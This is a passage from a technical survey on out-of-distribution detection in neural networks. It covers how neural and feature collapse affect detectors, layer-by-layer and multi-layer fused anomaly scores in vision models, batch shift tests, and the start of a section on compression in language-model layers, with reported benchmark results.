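| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

CenterLoss raised the classifier's accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but detection got worse. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance relies on, or make inputs that fall between clusters harder to notice.

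The evidence for a real difference is weak. The comparison used one random start for each version. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, which had an average AUROC of 0.9337 over five starts, with a spread of 0.0085. The gap of 0.0117 between the two versions is not much larger than that spread.

The calibration network had also trained on 5,000 house-number images and on Gaussian noise. The test used different images from the same two sources, so only the CIFAR-100 classes were a new kind of image for the detector. This exposure probably makes both versions look better than they would in use, but it doesn't obviously favor either, and the gap between them on CIFAR-100 was about the same as the average gap.

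### Classifiers trained on a single visual domain

Yang and colleagues make a broader case against collapse. Many deployed classifiers learn from images of a single kind, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. The features that distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph are the same for every tissue class, so they do not help predict the label. Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore suppresses them. The reasoning is similar to the proof of label blindness, which three of them also wrote, except that here the network has labels.

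A linear model shows the mechanism. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the input be

$$x=y\,a+s$$

where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes the activation $Ax$, and training penalizes large weights. Any weight on a direction perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving predictions, so the best $A$ responds only to $a$. If an OOD input differs from a normal one by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta=0$ and the two activations are identical, however large the shift. In this idealized model, the layer really does lose the information.

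To see how close real networks come to this, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight datasets, including tissue, satellite images, food and clothing. They measured the effective rank of the 2,048-dimensional activations:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\ln\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

Here $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of total variance along direction $i$, so variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. It was much higher for photographs of rocks and household waste, where images of the same class vary a lot.

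In the six collapsed datasets, OOD images still had more activation outside the main class directions than normal images did in 28 of 30 training runs. The difference may be too small for a given detector to use. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along one direction, and an OOD image is 0.05 away from their mean. This shift barely changes an ordinary distance, which is dominated by class directions with a spread of about 1. In a Mahalanobis distance, the same shift is five standard deviations. But designers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, and adding 0.01 here reduces the shift to half a standard deviation.

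Yang and colleagues prove that several standard scores must fail if OOD activations also stay close to the class directions and overlap with normal activations along them. They do not claim that every possible method of reading the activations would fail.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, borrows the missing detail from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on images from many domains. For each training image, they compute DINOv2's features and remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains, $u_{\text{dom}}$, mostly describes the variation within classes. A small added network $h$ must predict it from the classifier's activation $z$, and the training loss becomes

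$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(h(z),u_{\text{dom}})\big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. Only training uses DINOv2 and the added network, so running the monitor takes no extra compute.

They tested detection on images from other domains and on same-domain classes left out of training. The table gives average results for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 follows Zhang and colleagues' definition, the share of normal images flagged by mistake.

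| Network | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the single domain | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, usual training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% | 59.1% |

The two DINOv2 rows are for the same architecture with the same starting weights. Fine-tuning it to classify images from one domain made it far worse at detecting images from other domains but better at detecting new classes within that domain. A single detection score would not have shown both effects. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's effective rank fell during this fine-tuning.

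Teacher-guided training improved both results for ResNet-50 and raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 runs, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images. The gain can't be attributed to looser clusters alone, because the method also transfers knowledge from a model trained on far more varied images. Fine-tuned DINOv2 models, which already had that knowledge, improved much less. Detecting new classes within a domain remained difficult. At best, ResNet-50 still flagged 59% of normal images.

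Yang and colleagues also tried supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the activations of images in the same class and pushes different classes apart. Its effect on detecting new classes in the same domain depended on the detector. FPR95 worsened from 70.1% to 80.8% with the Mahalanobis distance but improved from 70.3% to 64.7% with a nearest-neighbor distance.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

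Neural collapse describes where a network maps normal images in feature space. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same place, so a monitor fails to detect it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clouds of points on a plane. An unconstrained network trained to separate the clouds mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clouds ended up on top of one of the classes.

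They studied models that place a Gaussian process on top of a network's activations. A Gaussian process is a predictor whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so it should recognize unfamiliar inputs if their activations are far from familiar ones. But its training objective encourages collapse. The objective includes a penalty for complexity,

$$\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert$$

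where $K$ holds the similarity between each pair of training activations and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Take two activations and a noise variance of 0.01. If their similarity is 0, the penalty is about 0.02. If they coincide, so that their similarity is 1, it is −3.9. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving activations together. Ordinary classifiers don't have this term, so the problem may be worse in these models than in the classifiers that most monitors read.

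The proposed remedy is to make the network $f$ roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The lower bound, with $L_1>0$, prevents different inputs from mapping to the same activation, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the activation.

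Van Amersfoort and colleagues aim for both bounds by combining two techniques. Spectral normalization divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch any vector, which limits $L_2$. Residual connections, the skip connections in a ResNet, supply the lower bound. Each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input, so $f(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

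$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.9$, one block can shrink a distance to a tenth of its original size, and ten blocks can shrink it to a ten-billionth, which may be too small for a monitor to use. Distances between images are also a poor guide to meaning. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in more pixels than photographs of a cat and a fox, so preserving those distances doesn't ensure that the fox will end up farther from the cats than another cat would.

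The constraint appeared to make a large difference in van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments. Without it, one Gaussian process model separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.959 with the constraint. A second model scored 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. But the unconstrained versions used VGG-19 and the constrained ones used a wide ResNet, so part of the improvement may come from the architecture.

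Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the idea to ordinary classifiers. It uses a ResNet with spectral normalization and a few changes that keep the network sensitive to its input, such as a version of ReLU that doesn't set all negative numbers to zero. After training, it fits a Gaussian density to the penultimate activations of each class. Haas and colleagues used this detector in 2022 and tested its parts separately, training 15 ResNet-18s for each combination. The table shows the mean AUROC on house numbers after 60 epochs.

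| Activations in training | DDU's other changes | Without spectral normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalized | No | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Not normalized | Yes | 0.889 | 0.912 |
| Normalized | No | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Normalized | Yes | 0.944 | 0.938 |

Spectral normalization helped a little when the activations were not normalized and made almost no difference when they were. Without normalized activations, the full DDU network's results had a standard deviation of 0.035 across random starts, larger than any effect of spectral normalization in the table. The test shows that a plain ResNet can detect house numbers well without an explicit limit on how far its layers stretch distances. All these networks had residual connections, so the test did not measure the effect of removing them.

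Spectral normalization also left the within-class spread nearly unchanged. Adding it without normalized activations or DDU's other changes moved the spread from 1.97 to 2.14. Normalizing the activations cut the spread to about 0.16, with or without spectral normalization, and detection improved. A network can evidently cluster normal images of a class much more tightly without drawing unfamiliar images into the cluster.

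### Networks with an explicit compression penalty

The variational information bottleneck adds to ordinary training the compression penalty that Tishby and coworkers proposed in theory. The network encodes each input as a probability distribution $p(z\mid x)$ instead of a single activation, and the loss includes the divergence of this distribution from a reference distribution $r(z)$ that is the same for all inputs:

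$$R(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\, r(z)\big)$$

This quantity is the rate, and its average over the training inputs is an upper bound on the information the layer contains about them.

The rate can also serve as an anomaly score. Training keeps it low for normal inputs, but nothing in the loss keeps it low for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the encoding is a single number with standard deviation 0.5, and the reference is a standard bell curve. An input encoded around 1 has a rate of 0.8 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while one encoded around 4 has a rate of 8.3. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, found in a case study that networks trained this way could detect OOD inputs better than ordinary networks could, although they had not been trained for detection.

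A monitor can therefore still be usable under deliberate compression. But the rate, like the other scores, misses an unfamiliar input encoded around 1, because that input looks entirely normal.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of detector causes some of the largest differences in detection, and the evidence for this is strong because it comes from fixed networks. Regmi and colleagues found that keeping or discarding the activation's length changed FPR95 on house numbers by 41 percentage points. In Ray's baseline tests on the same ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.679 and a nearest-neighbor distance had 0.897. That gap is nearly twenty times the effect of CenterLoss. An experiment with a single detector can't show whether collapse removed a signal or changed it so that the detector no longer picks it up.

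Detection also depends on the kind of shift, most clearly in the fine-tuned DINOv2 models. Features that separate airplanes from frogs may also respond to house numbers or textures, but features that separate types of tissue need not respond to a satellite photograph. This would explain why collapse harmed detection less in Haas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks than in Yang and colleagues' single-domain ones. This explanation is an inference, because no experiment here varied only the diversity of the training images while holding the number of classes and the detector fixed.

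A third possibility is that moderate collapse helps detection and extreme collapse hurts it. Haas and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks directly for collapse, with detection peaking within about five epochs. But by then they were no longer training on the usual classification loss, so the later decline may have come from the unusual training rather than from excessive collapse. Harun and colleagues' results also count against any simple optimum, because their one-layer and two-layer projectors produced about equally tight classes but very different detection.

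The choice of layer is the hardest of these factors to isolate. Haas and colleagues read the penultimate layer, Ray combined two stages of the network, and Harun and colleagues' best detector read a projector that ordinary classifiers don't have. In an ordinary network, depth, tightness and the type of feature all change together from one layer to the next. Fitting the same detector at every layer can show where it works best, but can't separate the effects of these three properties.

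## Layer-by-layer comparisons of anomaly detection in vision models

Most detectors for image classifiers use only the penultimate layer or the output. Some use neural collapse itself to recognize unfamiliar images, which shows that a tightly clustered layer can still hold a usable signal. To find out whether an earlier layer holds a better one, researchers run a layer sweep, applying the same kind of detector at every layer. In vision models, the last layer is often the best single layer for detecting new classes, but earlier layers are often better for noise, blur and texture. Combining a few layers sometimes works better than using the last layer alone.

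### Detectors built on neural collapse

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, score an image by how much of its penultimate activation lies in the directions that normal images use. They find the $d$ directions along which normal training activations vary most, project the activation $h(x)$ onto them with a matrix $P$, and compare the lengths:

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

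A low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The method relies on the observation that, late in training, the average OOD activation becomes nearly perpendicular to every class mean, so its projection is close to zero. The accompanying proof covers only this average, not individual images, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that the angle is rarely exactly 90 degrees.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the output layer's weights instead. Full collapse aligns each training image's activation, measured from the global mean $\mu_G$, with the weights $w_c$ for its class, but training does nothing to align unfamiliar images. Their Neural Collapse Inspired detector computes

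$$s(x)=\frac{w_c^\top(h(x)-\mu_G)}{\lVert h(x)-\mu_G\rVert}+\alpha\lVert h(x)\rVert_1$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, and again a low score is the alarming one. The first term measures direction. The second adds a small multiple of the activation's size (the sum of its entries' absolute values), because collapse pushes familiar classes away from the origin. Liu and Qin chose $\alpha$ using images of random noise as stand-ins for anomalies.

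The triangle of cats, dogs and trucks shows what each signal can detect. Its center is at the origin, its corners are at distance 1 from the center, and the layer has a third direction perpendicular to the triangle.

| Where the image lands | NECO ratio | Cosine with the "cat" weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cat corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 towards the cat corner and 0.4 out of the plane | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
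| Halfway between the cat and dog corners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 towards the cat corner, in the plane | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The NECO ratio flags only the image outside the plane. The cosine flags that image and the one between two classes, and length flags the one near the center. No score can flag an unfamiliar image that lands on the cat corner.

On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, NECO had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over five OOD datasets, compared with 45.0% for the maximum softmax probability. Much of this performance came from the output layer, because for transformers Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NECO's penultimate-layer ratio by the largest logit. The ratio alone had an FPR95 of 33.8%, slightly worse than the largest logit alone (33.1%). The product did better than either, so the penultimate layer added information that the largest logit lacked.

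Ben Ammar and colleagues also picked the best $d$ for each OOD dataset, which nobody can do for a deployed monitor. However, they found that performance changes little once $d$ is large enough. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best $d$ was 130 against CIFAR-100 and 250 against house numbers. If collapse were complete, $d = 9$ would be enough, so normal activations in this network evidently spread well beyond the directions that separate the classes.

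Liu and Qin compared both detectors with older ones on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.816 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.922 | 0.826 |
| NECO | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| Liu and Qin, direction only | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| Liu and Qin, direction and size | 0.905 | 0.886 |

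Neither network had fully collapsed, so these scores need only a tendency toward collapse. Activation size made no difference on CIFAR-10 but helped a lot on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result fits Haas and colleagues' finding that such a network gives familiar and unfamiliar images activations of similar size. On CIFAR-10, both detectors improved only slightly on the softmax baseline, and the nearest-neighbor distance, which does not rely on collapse, did better than both.

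*EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns much the same ratio into an angle and adds the entropy of the class probabilities. Across three ImageNet models and four OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 0.909 for the angle alone, 0.825 for the entropy alone and 0.927 for their sum. The penultimate layer again held a signal that the output entropy missed.

Scores computed from the penultimate layer are weak at detecting changes in appearance. With the vision transformer, NECO's AUROC was 0.966 on far OOD images and 0.905 on near ones, but only 0.735 on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested twelve other detectors on this model, all of which use the penultimate layer or the output, and none did noticeably better.

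### Energy scores at every layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for the missing signal earlier in the network. They applied the energy score, normally a function of the logits, to the entries $a_{l,i}$ of every layer $l$:

$$E_l(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{a_{l,i}(x)}$$

They then compared the logits with the best hidden layer, which they identified using the OOD test images themselves. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was as follows:

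| Shift | Logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, near OOD | 0.876 | 0.903 |
| New classes, far OOD | 0.912 | 0.960 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.844 | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
| Changed brightness | 0.565 | 0.830 |
| Glass blur | 0.858 | 0.885 |

The best hidden layer beat the logits on all 19 types of corruption, raising the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.94, a much larger gain than for new classes. The best layers for new classes tended to be late in the network. For corruptions, layers throughout the network beat the logits, and Guglielmo and Masana single out the first layers as good candidates. This makes sense because noise changes the edges and local contrasts that early layers respond to, and a classifier benefits from ignoring such changes in later layers.

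The advantage was less consistent in other networks. Guglielmo and Masana also tested EfficientNet-B7 and a vision transformer, and trained models on CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Across all combinations, the logits beat every hidden layer in six of twelve comparisons on near OOD images and in two of twelve on far OOD images. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the logits scored 0.909 on far OOD images and the best hidden layer scored 0.761. But in an EfficientNet trained on the full ImageNet, using hidden layers raised the near OOD result from 0.652 to 0.852.

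These comparisons favor hidden layers because they choose the best layer using the test anomalies. A real monitor cannot be tuned on the anomalies it will meet, and the best layer changed with the dataset and sometimes between training runs. The comparisons also put hidden layers at a disadvantage by scoring them with energy, which is a crude summary of a layer's activations. The exponential makes the largest entries dominate, so the score mostly measures how strongly a few units respond, regardless of which units they are. A distance score or a probe might detect anomalies at layers where energy does not.

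### Scores that point the wrong way

Some of the best hidden layers in these experiments gave OOD images lower energy than normal ones, the reverse of what happens at the logits. Guglielmo and Masana reported results for whichever direction worked. If a layer's AUROC is 0.1, reversing its score gives 0.9, but someone who does not know to reverse it will build a monitor that is much worse than chance.

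Training with a classification loss raises the logit of the correct class, so an unfamiliar image tends to have lower logits and higher energy. At a hidden layer, training doesn't determine whether an unfamiliar image will raise or lower the score. Early units can respond more strongly when noise adds edges to an image, or less strongly when fog removes them. A monitor could avoid guessing the direction by flagging scores that are either unusually high or unusually low for normal images. With 2.5% of normal images in each tail, it would accept 95% of them, the same as a one-sided threshold with 5% in one tail, but an anomaly in either direction would have to be more extreme to trigger an alarm.

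The same problem can occur at the last layer. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on medical images and captions. With brain MRI as normal data, one model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.086 on far OOD images. The score rated the anomalies as more normal than the MRI scans, but the layer still separated the two groups well, since reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.914. A result below 0.5 is therefore evidence of a bad score rather than lost information.

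### Seven backbones and one fixed reader

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) covers the broadest range of models in these comparisons. It tests seven families of pretrained vision models, including DINOv2, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions), and vision transformers trained on labels.

CLIP turns an image into a vector $I(x)$ and a text into a vector $T(y)$, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To use it as a classifier, one writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each familiar class. The detection score is a maximum softmax probability over the captions, with the cosine similarities in place of logits:

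$$S(x)=\max_y\frac{e^{\cos(I(x),T(y))/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\cos(I(x),T(y'))/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the score favors the best match. Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored intermediate layers without any new training. For CLIP, they passed the activation of each intermediate layer $\ell$ through the projection that the model normally applies to the last layer. For classifiers, they applied the output layer to each earlier activation.

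With ImageNet as the normal data, most models detected OOD images best at the final layer, and early layers did badly. Exceptions included an early layer in a CLIP ResNet and a lower FPR95 at the third layer of DINOv2, but switching from the last layer to a single earlier one gave small and unreliable gains at best.

This result concerns only the information that the final head can extract, and the layers may contain much more. In the earlier example of animals photographed by day and night, suppose an early layer stores the light number first and the animal number second, while the head is trained on the opposite order. The head's output will be meaningless, although a probe fitted to that layer would work perfectly. Skip connections reduce this mismatch but do not remove it. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that early layers in supervised transformers gave nearly uniform class probabilities.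 That could mean that the layers contained little information about the classes, or only that the head could not extract it. The mismatch was worse for some ResNets because their early activations had the wrong number of dimensions and needed an extra random projection before the head could process them.

### Averaging scores over several layers

Although early layers did poorly alone, adding a few of them to the last layer often helped. For a set of layers $C$, the fused score is the average

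$$S_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell\in C}S_\ell(x)$$

Averaging anomaly scores from two layers can improve detection when both layers separate normal from anomalous inputs and make different errors. Suppose normal and anomalous scores at one layer follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If a second layer has the same gap and independent errors, averaging keeps the gap at 2 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.71, which raises the AUROC to 0.98. If the second layer has independent errors but no gap, averaging halves the gap to 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.84. If both layers have the same gap and identical errors, the AUROC stays at 0.92.

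Fusion therefore helps when layers are individually useful and make different mistakes. Meza De la Jara and colleagues offer a proof that fusion also widens the average gap beyond that of the best layer. This cannot hold for a plain average, because the average of several gaps is never larger than the largest of them, so the benefit must come from steadier scores.

With the CLIP model ViT-B/16, the average FPR95 fell from 42.27% to 30.70%:

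| OOD images | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.67% | 15.98% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.41% | 45.58% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.67% | 35.71% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% |

Detection improved most on Textures, as one might expect if early layers keep surface detail that the last layer drops. It got worse on SUN, even though it improved on Places, another set of scenes. The result also depended on the model. ViT-B/32, a coarser version of the same transformer, improved on all four datasets (from 45.61% to 29.01% on average), while the larger ViT-L/14 barely changed (37.16% and 37.09%). Supervised transformers gained little from fusion. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to layers that differ in what they represent but still tend to predict the same class.

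Fusion also improved near-OOD detection, raising AUROC from 0.735 to 0.810 on one benchmark and from 0.627 to 0.704 on another. So early layers can help detect new classes as well as textures, at least with a detector this simple.

A better score at the last layer could help more than adding layers. CSP, which compares each image with a large set of captions for things outside the familiar classes, had an FPR95 of 17.51% on the same ViT-B/16 using the last layer alone. Adding intermediate layers lowered this to 15.52%. A better score could evidently extract from the last layer much, though not all, of what the simple score gained from earlier layers.

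Fusion requires a modest amount of extra memory. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' tests, reading all the layers raised peak memory by an average of 3% to 12%, depending on the model.

### Choosing layers without seeing anomalies

The number and choice of layers matter, and a designer usually has only normal data to choose with. Meza De la Jara and colleagues' rule is to prefer the set of layers whose fused scores are most concentrated on normal images. They compute the fused score for a sample of unlabeled normal images, sort the scores into bins and find the share $p_b$ in each. They then select the set with the lowest entropy:

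$$H(C)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

Suppose one set of layers puts 90% of normal images in one bin and 10% in another, while a second set spreads them evenly over four bins. The entropies are 0.47 and 2 bits, so the rule picks the first set. Meza De la Jara and colleagues consider only sets that include the last layer and have at most five layers. A twelve-layer transformer has 562 such sets, and searching them took about 50 seconds.

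The reasoning is that if normal scores are concentrated, anomalous ones are more likely to fall outside their range. But like a measure of neural collapse, the rule considers only normal inputs, so a detector that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy despite being useless. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that sets with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95 in two CLIP models, which supports the rule. But choosing layers at random did about as well on average, though with much more variable results.

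They also argue that designers must choose layers separately for each normal dataset. Only four layer sets were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and a second dataset. Yet these four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset, so a shared choice would have been only slightly worse.

Rai and colleagues found a practical weakness when they applied the rule to medical images, with fewer than 1,000 normal images available. Changing the number of bins changed which layers the rule selected, and AUROC varied by up to 19.3 percentage points. They replaced the single histogram with five, using 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, and averaged the entropies. The table compares AUROC for the last layer and for both versions of the rule, in two medical models:

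| Model and images | Last layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
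| BioMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

Five histograms did nearly as well as one or better in every row, and far better in some. Neither version was useful on near OOD tissue, which came from other cancers, species and scanners, and in BioMedCLIP both did worse there than the last layer. When Rai and colleagues tested single layers in UniMedCLIP, their results also differed from those on ImageNet. Early layers were best for tissue slides, where texture matters, and middle layers were best for brain scans.

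### Detectors fitted to each layer

Multi-layer detectors are older than CLIP. The original Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, combined distances from several layers. In 2020, Chandramouli Shama Sastry and Sageev Oore used Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together. Their detector stores the range of these values for each class and adds up, across all layers, how far a new image's values fall outside those ranges.

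The Mahalanobis version has done poorly in later tests. In the results that Guglielmo and Masana take from OpenOOD for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an average AUROC of 0.604 on near OOD images and 0.739 on far ones, well below the energy of the logits, though it reached 0.992 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that hidden activations do not follow the Gaussian distributions that the method assumes. They instead combined the energies of all layers, using three distance or reconstruction scores. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.851 on near OOD images and 0.890 on far ones, compared with 0.876 and 0.912 for the logits alone. Including every layer evidently adds noise as well as signal, as in the calculation with an uninformative layer.

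In 2019, Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka published a monitor for perception in safety-critical systems such as automated driving. For each training image, it records which ReLU units in a layer near the output are on. It stores the patterns seen for each class, along with patterns that differ in only a few units, and raises an alarm if a new image produces a pattern outside the stored set for its predicted class. In 2020, Thomas Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling proposed a version that stores the range of each unit's values, so it can also detect a unit that is on but has far too high a value. Engineers can easily check an alarm from either design because they can see which units caused it, but both designs miss unfamiliar images that produce familiar patterns.

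More recent detectors also learn what is normal at each layer. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes each class's mean activation at every hidden convolutional layer. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to these means at each layer, then combines the results across layers.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a sparse autoencoder at each chosen layer of a frozen classifier. This small network converts each activation into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image, and is trained to rebuild the activation from that list. At each layer, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's list and the average list for its predicted class. It then averages these similarities over the layers.

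For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 on eight sets of new classes, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older detectors. For ResNet-50, the gap was much smaller, at 0.896 compared with 0.893. Using several layers worked better than using the last layer alone on every dataset. A plain nearest-neighbor distance on the transformer's activations improved more than the method did when given the extra layers, so the benefit does not depend on sparse features. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse with the extra layers.

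Because Karmacharya and colleagues fit a separate reader at each layer, their sweep is a better test of what each layer contains than a sweep with a fixed head. In the transformer, earlier layers worked best for Textures and for the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The last layer worked best for NINCO, a set of new classes chosen to be close to ImageNet's, and for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar classes. ImageNet-R is a covariate shift, so the distinction between semantic and covariate shift doesn't fully predict the best depth. It may matter as much whether the change is in fine surface detail or in the picture's overall style. A different detector might still find the corruption signal at the last layer.

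### Shifts in a stream of images

A monitor that watches for a change in the data can average over many images, so it can work with a much weaker signal. If a shift moves the average of some activation by $\delta$, and that activation normally varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift in the mean of $n$ independent images, measured in standard errors, is

$$z=\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

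A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is almost undetectable in a single image, with an AUROC of 0.53. Over 1,000 images, $z$ is about 3.2, and a test that gives a false alarm on 5% of normal batches will detect the shift about 94% of the time. Compression that shrinks the shift without erasing it increases the number of images needed. If a late layer shrinks the shift to a tenth of its size relative to the remaining variation, the test needs a hundred times as many images.

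The standard comparison is *Failing Loudly*, by Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton (2019). They reduced images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 objects to shorter vectors in several ways, then used statistical tests to compare a new batch with earlier data. The best method overall tested each of a classifier's softmax probabilities separately, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. It beat alternatives such as principal components of the pixels, random projections and autoencoder codes.

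The study did not sweep the classifier's hidden layers, so this result does not show that monitoring the output is better than monitoring a hidden layer. The output also has a statistical advantage because it has fewer entries. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, tests on ten output entries each need a p-value below 0.005, while tests on 512 penultimate entries each need one below about 0.0001. A hidden layer therefore needs a clearer signal, unless the designer summarizes the layer in fewer numbers.

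In Badea and colleagues' more recent chest X-ray trials, monitoring the penultimate layer caught far more of the altered streams than monitoring the logits did. But those streams were altered with blur and low contrast, the kind of change that classifiers learn to ignore. A change in disease prevalence would show up directly in the class probabilities, so there is reason to monitor both the output and a hidden layer.

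## Where language models compress their representations

Language models compress most visibly in their middle layers, not their last ones. By one common measure, a prompt's activations in these layers can lie almost entirely along a single direction. Yet the same layers often give the best activations for classifying and comparing texts. This is possible because much of the measured compression comes from one very large vector at the first token, which holds no information about later tokens.

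### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

An image classifier typically sorts images into ten to a thousand classes, while a language model predicts the next token at every position from a vocabulary of many thousands (about 128,000 in Llama 3). The symmetric arrangement of neural collapse needs $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes, so 128,000 tokens cannot form it in activations with 4,096 dimensions. Text also lacks clean classes, since some tokens are far more common than others and the same words can have many continuations.

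The layers also work differently. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Write $x_i$ for token $i$'s vector when it enters a layer and $x_i'$ for the vector that leaves:

$$z_i=x_i+\text{Attention}(x_0,\dots,x_i),\qquad x_i'=z_i+\text{MLP}(z_i)$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small fully connected network, processes each token separately. A layer can erase a detail from a token's representation only by adding something that cancels it, but it can much more easily bury the detail by adding something far larger.

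### Middle layers as text embeddings

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several kinds of language model. To measure compression, they put the vectors of a prompt's tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computed the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives $p_j$, the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along direction $j$. The prompt entropy is

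$$H(Z)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

This measure is low when one direction dominates, like the effective rank that Yang and colleagues measured in image classifiers, but it is computed over the tokens of one prompt instead of many separate inputs.

Curvature, a geometric measure, is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. Invariance measures test whether the representations of two copies of a prompt with different random typos stay close together.

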